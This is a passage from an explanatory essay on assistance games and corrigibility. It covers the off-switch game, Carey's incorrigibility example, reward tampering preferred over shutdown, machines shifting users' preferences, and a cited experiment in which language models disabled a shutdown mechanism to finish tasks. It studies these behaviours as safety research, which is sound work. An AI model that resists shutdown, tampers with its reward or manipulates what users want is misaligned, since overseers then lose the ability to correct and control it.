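The robot therefore puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had placed their block on top instead, the robot would have become certain of the wrong shape and finished it with a block at the side. If a robot of this kind initially assigns a probability of more than two thirds to the wrong shape, the person cannot correct it, wherever they place their block.

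A *pragmatic* robot assumes that the person is trying to be understood. Somebody who wanted the other shape would have started on top, because that would have made their goal clear immediately. So when the person puts a block at the side, the robot infers that they want both blocks at the side, and this is correct whatever the robot believed at first.

This works in games where each goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested it by calculation, without human participants. The pragmatic reading is also risky, because a person who wanted the other shape might start at the side without thinking about the robot. The pragmatic robot would then misunderstand, while the literal one would have guessed correctly.

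*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play many rounds and have to develop a common language from nothing. It gives the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee. Over time, the pair's average reward reaches at least about 63 percent of what the best possible pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share in every such game, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

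The guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too. It also assumes the assistant sees the true reward after each round, which in practice would mean measuring how well each action had served the person. If people could measure that reliably, they would have much less need for an assistance game.

### What happens once the machine has learned enough?

A machine that defers because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it is certain enough, which can happen quickly. Suppose the person in the off-switch example errs 10 percent of the time, and the robot asks once and gets approval. The odds that the action is good rise from 4:1 to 36:1. If the robot considers the same action again, acting without asking is worth about 9.2 and asking again is worth about 8.7, even if the person's second judgement is independent of the first.

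In this case the robot's behaviour is sensible, since an assistant that asked permission for everything twice would be a nuisance. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate about whether such conditional obedience is desirable. The case for it is that a machine with correct beliefs overrides people only when this helps them on average. The case against it is that people want an off-switch mainly for when the machine's beliefs are wrong.

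Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another reason the robot might stop deferring. In their game, the robot can learn about the action's value only from the person's decision. If it could learn this some other way, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. For instance, if the person errs 20 percent of the time, deferring is worth 8 − 2.4 = 5.6. If the robot could get the same information from records of the person's past choices, with an error rate of 5 percent, relying on the records would be worth 8 − 0.6 = 7.4, so the robot would use them instead of deferring.

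### Mistakes that the machine cannot doubt

The machine's uncertainty covers only the possibilities that its designers included. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when they make a mistake that those possibilities don't cover. (CIRL is an earlier term for assistance games.) In its example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on preferences that only the person knows. There is also a 10 percent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign in the reward formula. A robot with this error calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54.

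The faulty robot is still uncertain about what the person wants, but every possibility it considers favours the risky action, so no order, even one to shut down, can change its choice. The disaster happens 5 percent of the time and lowers the average by 2.5. Even if the robot earned the maximum of 2 in every other case, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6.

Carey compares this with a robot that engineers have hard-coded to shut down when told to, whatever it calculates. The person can order the safe action, then order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky route anyway. This yields 1 when the formula is right and nothing when it is wrong, for an average of 0.9. But the hard-coded switch also fails if the faulty robot can plan a route around the place where the switch works. Giving the robot as much reward for shutting down as it expected to get otherwise helps if avoiding the switch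 has a small disadvantage for the robot, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small benefit.

A wrong estimate of human error can have the same effect even if the code has no bugs. Suppose people err 5 percent of the time, but the robot estimates 40 percent. Deferring is actually worth 7.4, but the robot calculates its value as 8 − 4.8 = 3.2, so it acts at once because acting is worth 4.

Designers could make the machine uncertain about whether it contains typing errors or misjudges people, which would restore some of its reason to obey. They could also have the machine obey for a trial period and check whether its model predicts the orders it receives. Carey replies that each measure catches only the errors that somebody anticipated, and that no computer can reason about every possible world and every possible set of values. He would rather rely on one small piece of code that engineers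 can verify than on the machine's prior being flawless.

This seems to be the most serious objection. Uncertainty is still useful, because a machine that doubts part of its objective is easier to correct than one that doubts none of it. But the objection is a good reason to keep a separate off-switch too.

### Who can see more?

Whether a machine should defer to a person also depends on what each can see. If the person can see more, deferring can be the better choice even for a machine that knows the person's preferences perfectly. For example, a gardener might stop a robot mower because there is a child behind the hedge. The mower knows that hurting the child would be terrible but not that the child is there, and the order is evidence that it has missed something.

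If the machine sees more than the person, it may attribute the person's order to ignorance. Someone who watches a robot through one camera might make the wrong decision 40 percent of the time, which is above the limit of one third in the off-switch example. The robot would then ignore the order, even when the camera showed something important that the robot had overlooked.

*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a machine playing an assistance game will shut down when it should. Two of them are that the machine knows what the person has observed and that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. Both are hard to meet. For example, an office worker supervising a program that reads thousands of documents an hour has seen only a few of them, and the program may not know which.

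Uncertainty about facts does not by itself make a machine accept shutdown if it still treats a written reward as final. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers machines that maximise expected reward but cannot see the whole state of the world. Shutdown earns them nothing from then on, while tampering with the reward earns more than twice the best ordinary reward at every later step. The paper proves that such a machine will prefer tampering to shutdown if it plans far enough ahead, however unsure it is about its surroundings.

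### Preferences that change or conflict

An assistance game also assumes that people have definite preferences for the machine to learn. Among the problems Russell lists with this is that people often act against their own preferences because they cannot think far enough ahead. If a machine assumed that a chess player was perfectly rational, it might conclude from a losing move that the player wanted to lose. To avoid this, the machine needs a good model of how people make mistakes. Errors in such a model caused trouble in the off-switch example.

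Preferences also change, and a machine may be able to change them. There is good evidence that social media feeds can shift people's political views. Suppose the best service a machine can provide is worth 5 to somebody now, but it could instead persuade them to want something simpler, which they would then value at 9. If the objective counts whatever the person wants at the time, the machine scores higher by persuading them. Its estimate of their preferences then no longer just describes them, because its actions affect those preferences.

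Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow preferences to differ from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed before the game begins. They prove fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn if preferences respond to earlier rounds. Their main guarantee therefore does not cover an assistant that influences what its user wants.

Some researchers, including Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), think that preferences are the wrong target. Kanwal and Tran give reasons to doubt that there is a single set of preferences to find. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and general values, which can all conflict. Someone who has given up smoking may still reach for a cigarette, and a machine that learns from behaviour has to decide whether to count the craving or the decision to quit. People's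 answers also depend on how they are asked. In a classic experiment, people were more willing to accept a medical treatment when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, though the two rates gave the same information.

Kanwal and Tran want designers to control how AI systems influence the development of preferences, for example by limiting manipulation and favouring changes that people would endorse on reflection. This addresses a gap in the assistance game, but somebody still has to define manipulation and endorsement well enough for a machine to act on them, which is a version of the original difficulty of writing down an objective.

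When a machine affects several people, it also has to weigh their preferences against each other. Eckersley points out that a machine that learns from people still faces the impossibility theorems of Arrhenius and other philosophers if it ends up with a complete ranking of outcomes. People's own judgements about populations conflict, and the machine will learn that conflict from them. He suggests leaving some comparisons open, and proves that at least two judgements in each conflicting cycle have to stay open. If only one were open, the others would together settle it.

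### Does safety need incomplete preferences?

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that individuals also cannot settle some comparisons. Suppose a company asks someone to choose between a blunt answer to a grieving customer and a gentle but less informative one. The person may find that neither answer is better, but that they are not equally good either. If they were equally good, a small improvement to one would make it the better answer, and here it might not.

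Companies that collect ratings for language models usually require people to choose between answers. Someone who cannot compare two answers may pick one at random and reverse the choice the next day. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this makes the person look irrational to the machine. In the off-switch example, if a machine took half of someone's choices to be mistakes, it would set e to 0.5 and stop deferring to them, even on questions where they never err. The remedy is to let people say that they cannot compare two options, and to build machines that can represent this inability to compare.

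They also argue that no finite reward for obeying a shutdown order is safe. If obeying is worth 1,000 points, a machine will disobey for a task worth 1,001. They cite an experiment in which several leading language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most of the models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, where developers put instructions that should take priority.

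Their solution gives shutdown *lexical* priority. A dictionary orders words by their first letter, and by their second only when the first letters match. The machine would likewise first compare how well two actions obey the shutdown order, and would consider the task only to break ties. No amount of success at the task could then outweigh disobedience. Economists call such preferences *non-Archimedean*, because one consideration counts infinitely more than another.

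Strict priority gives the right answer when the effects of each action are certain, but it becomes awkward when actions carry small risks. If delivering a parcel had a one in a billion chance of damaging the receiver for shutdown orders, and staying in the depot had none, strict priority would keep the machine in the depot, however valuable the parcel was. Engineers could tell the machine to ignore risks below some threshold, but they would have to choose the threshold, and the machine could still take many risks below it that added up to a large one.
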